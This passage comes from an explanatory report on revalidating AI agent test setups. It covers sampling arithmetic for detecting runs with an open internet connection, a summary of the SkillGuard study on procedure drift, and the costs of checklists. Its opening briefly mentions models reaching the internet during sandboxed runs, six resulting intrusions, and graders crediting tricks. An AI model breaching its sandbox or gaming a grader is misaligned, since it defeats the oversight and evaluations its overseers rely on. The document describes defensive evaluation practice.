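For a 95% chance, the sample would have to be large enough that

(1 − n/141,006)^6 = 0.05

which gives n ≈ 55,000. At ten minutes a run, that would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

However, those six are only the intrusions. If 600 runs had an open connection, as supposed earlier, a random sample of about 700 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Finding an open connection would therefore take far less reading than finding an intrusion, its rarest consequence, provided that the transcripts show whether the connection was open. A transcript won't show this if the model never tried to reach the internet.

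A connection test before each run avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model does. Testing all 141,006 runs at ten seconds each would take about 390 hours of computer time, which the company could spread over many machines. Anthropic concluded that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Sampling transcripts is still useful after that, because a connection test can't show whether the agent misunderstood its task or the grader gave credit for a trick. Reading even 100 transcripts would reveal either problem if it were common.

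### Automatic checks for drift

Software teams have tools that warn them when a package has a new version or a web address has changed, but a warning doesn't necessarily mean that a procedure has stopped working. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in "skills", written procedures that AI agents follow for jobs such as setting up a service.

Their program, SkillGuard, lists the facts about the outside world that a skill mentions, such as web addresses, version numbers and settings. A language model labels each fact as operational if the skill relies on it, or incidental if it doesn't, and SkillGuard checks only the operational ones. For example, it checks a version number in an installation command but ignores the same number in a comment. The invented company made a similar distinction when it shortened its list of preconditions.

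The researchers assembled 880 test cases. In 281 of them, a change had made the skill out of date. The other 599 were controls, in which nothing had changed or the change didn't matter. The researchers also tried SkillGuard on 49 real skills without giving it information about what had changed.

| Method | Drift found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Checking values without regard to their role | 30% | 40% |
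| SkillGuard with the weakest language model | 24% | 0% |
| SkillGuard with the best language model | 76% | 0% |
| SkillGuard on 49 real skills | 55% | 7% |

Someone who scanned 100 sound procedures with the cruder method would get about 40 false alarms. Investigating them at 15 minutes each would take ten hours, and the person doing it would learn that alarms are usually wrong. SkillGuard's result of zero false alarms on 599 controls is impressive, but the controls came from only 49 skills, so they are less varied than controls from 599 different skills would be. The two apparent false alarms among the real skills later turned out to be genuine drift.

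The missed cases are the bigger weakness. By the original labels, 22 of the 49 real skills had drifted, and SkillGuard flagged 12 of them. A team that treated the absence of an alarm as re-certification would have approved the 35 unflagged skills, ten of which (29%) had drifted.

SkillGuard detected simple changes best. With the best language model, it found all the changed web addresses and version numbers, but only 60–67% of the changes to configurations and data formats. For the invented company, a similar program might detect that a command in the rollback script no longer exists, but it would not detect that restoring the old version takes 70 minutes. In the researchers' comparison, a simulated trial run of the skill found all the drift without false alarms, but a real trial run needs a complete working environment.

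The study also suggests that an alarm should at least identify what changed and which step depends on it. A language model successfully repaired a skill 10% of the time when told only that the skill was "stale", 60% when given a plain description of the change, and 78% when given the specific assumption that had failed. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. Fan and colleagues did not study responses to the alarms over months or years, so it is unclear whether people would keep reading them.

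### Cost and the risk of another tick

A full revalidation might take three people at the invented company a week, or about 120 hours, which is too much to repeat for every run. Tests of isolation, filters and logging take little effort once automated, but solving tasks by hand and restoring the old version take enough work to reserve for relevant changes and scheduled reviews. A team with only an afternoon could start by attempting a connection from a test machine and sending a test request through every known access path. Both tests are quick, and ordinary use may not reveal the faults they detect for months.

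Automatic checks can also obstruct the work. Suppose a run can't start until 15 checks pass, and each wrongly fails 1% of the time. If these failures are independent, they will block 14% of runs (1 − 0.99^15), and staff will soon want a way to switch the checks off. Repeating a failed check once would cut this to about 0.15%, but the company should keep the original failure on record, because a connection that is open only some of the time would also pass on the second attempt.

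Adding lines to the checklist won't necessarily make it safer. Huo and colleagues list ten questions about an organisation's readiness to deploy an agent, including questions on logging, pass marks, a full test in a realistic environment and monitoring after release. They suggest how to do each item, and most of their advice is sensible. But their suggestion for the question on human oversight and rollback procedures covers only which decisions people should review. An organisation could follow it fully without ever restoring an old version.

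Their article is a position paper, and they have not tried the list on an organisation. They acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to tell when an agent has been tested enough. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests dealt with matters such as security, speed and resilience. The invented company's checklist mostly covers these matters, so the company may have to write many of its tests from scratch.

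Revalidation can become another routine in which people tick boxes without doing the work. Requiring people to attach the output of each test makes this harder, but someone could attach last month's output, or an automatic test could keep reporting success after it has stopped working. The form should include "failed" and "not tested" as well as "passed", and managers should be suspicious if nobody ever marks anything but "passed". If several revalidations in a row find no problems, the procedure may be sound or the checks may no longer work. To find out which, someone outside the team can plant a harmless fault and see whether the next revalidation finds it.
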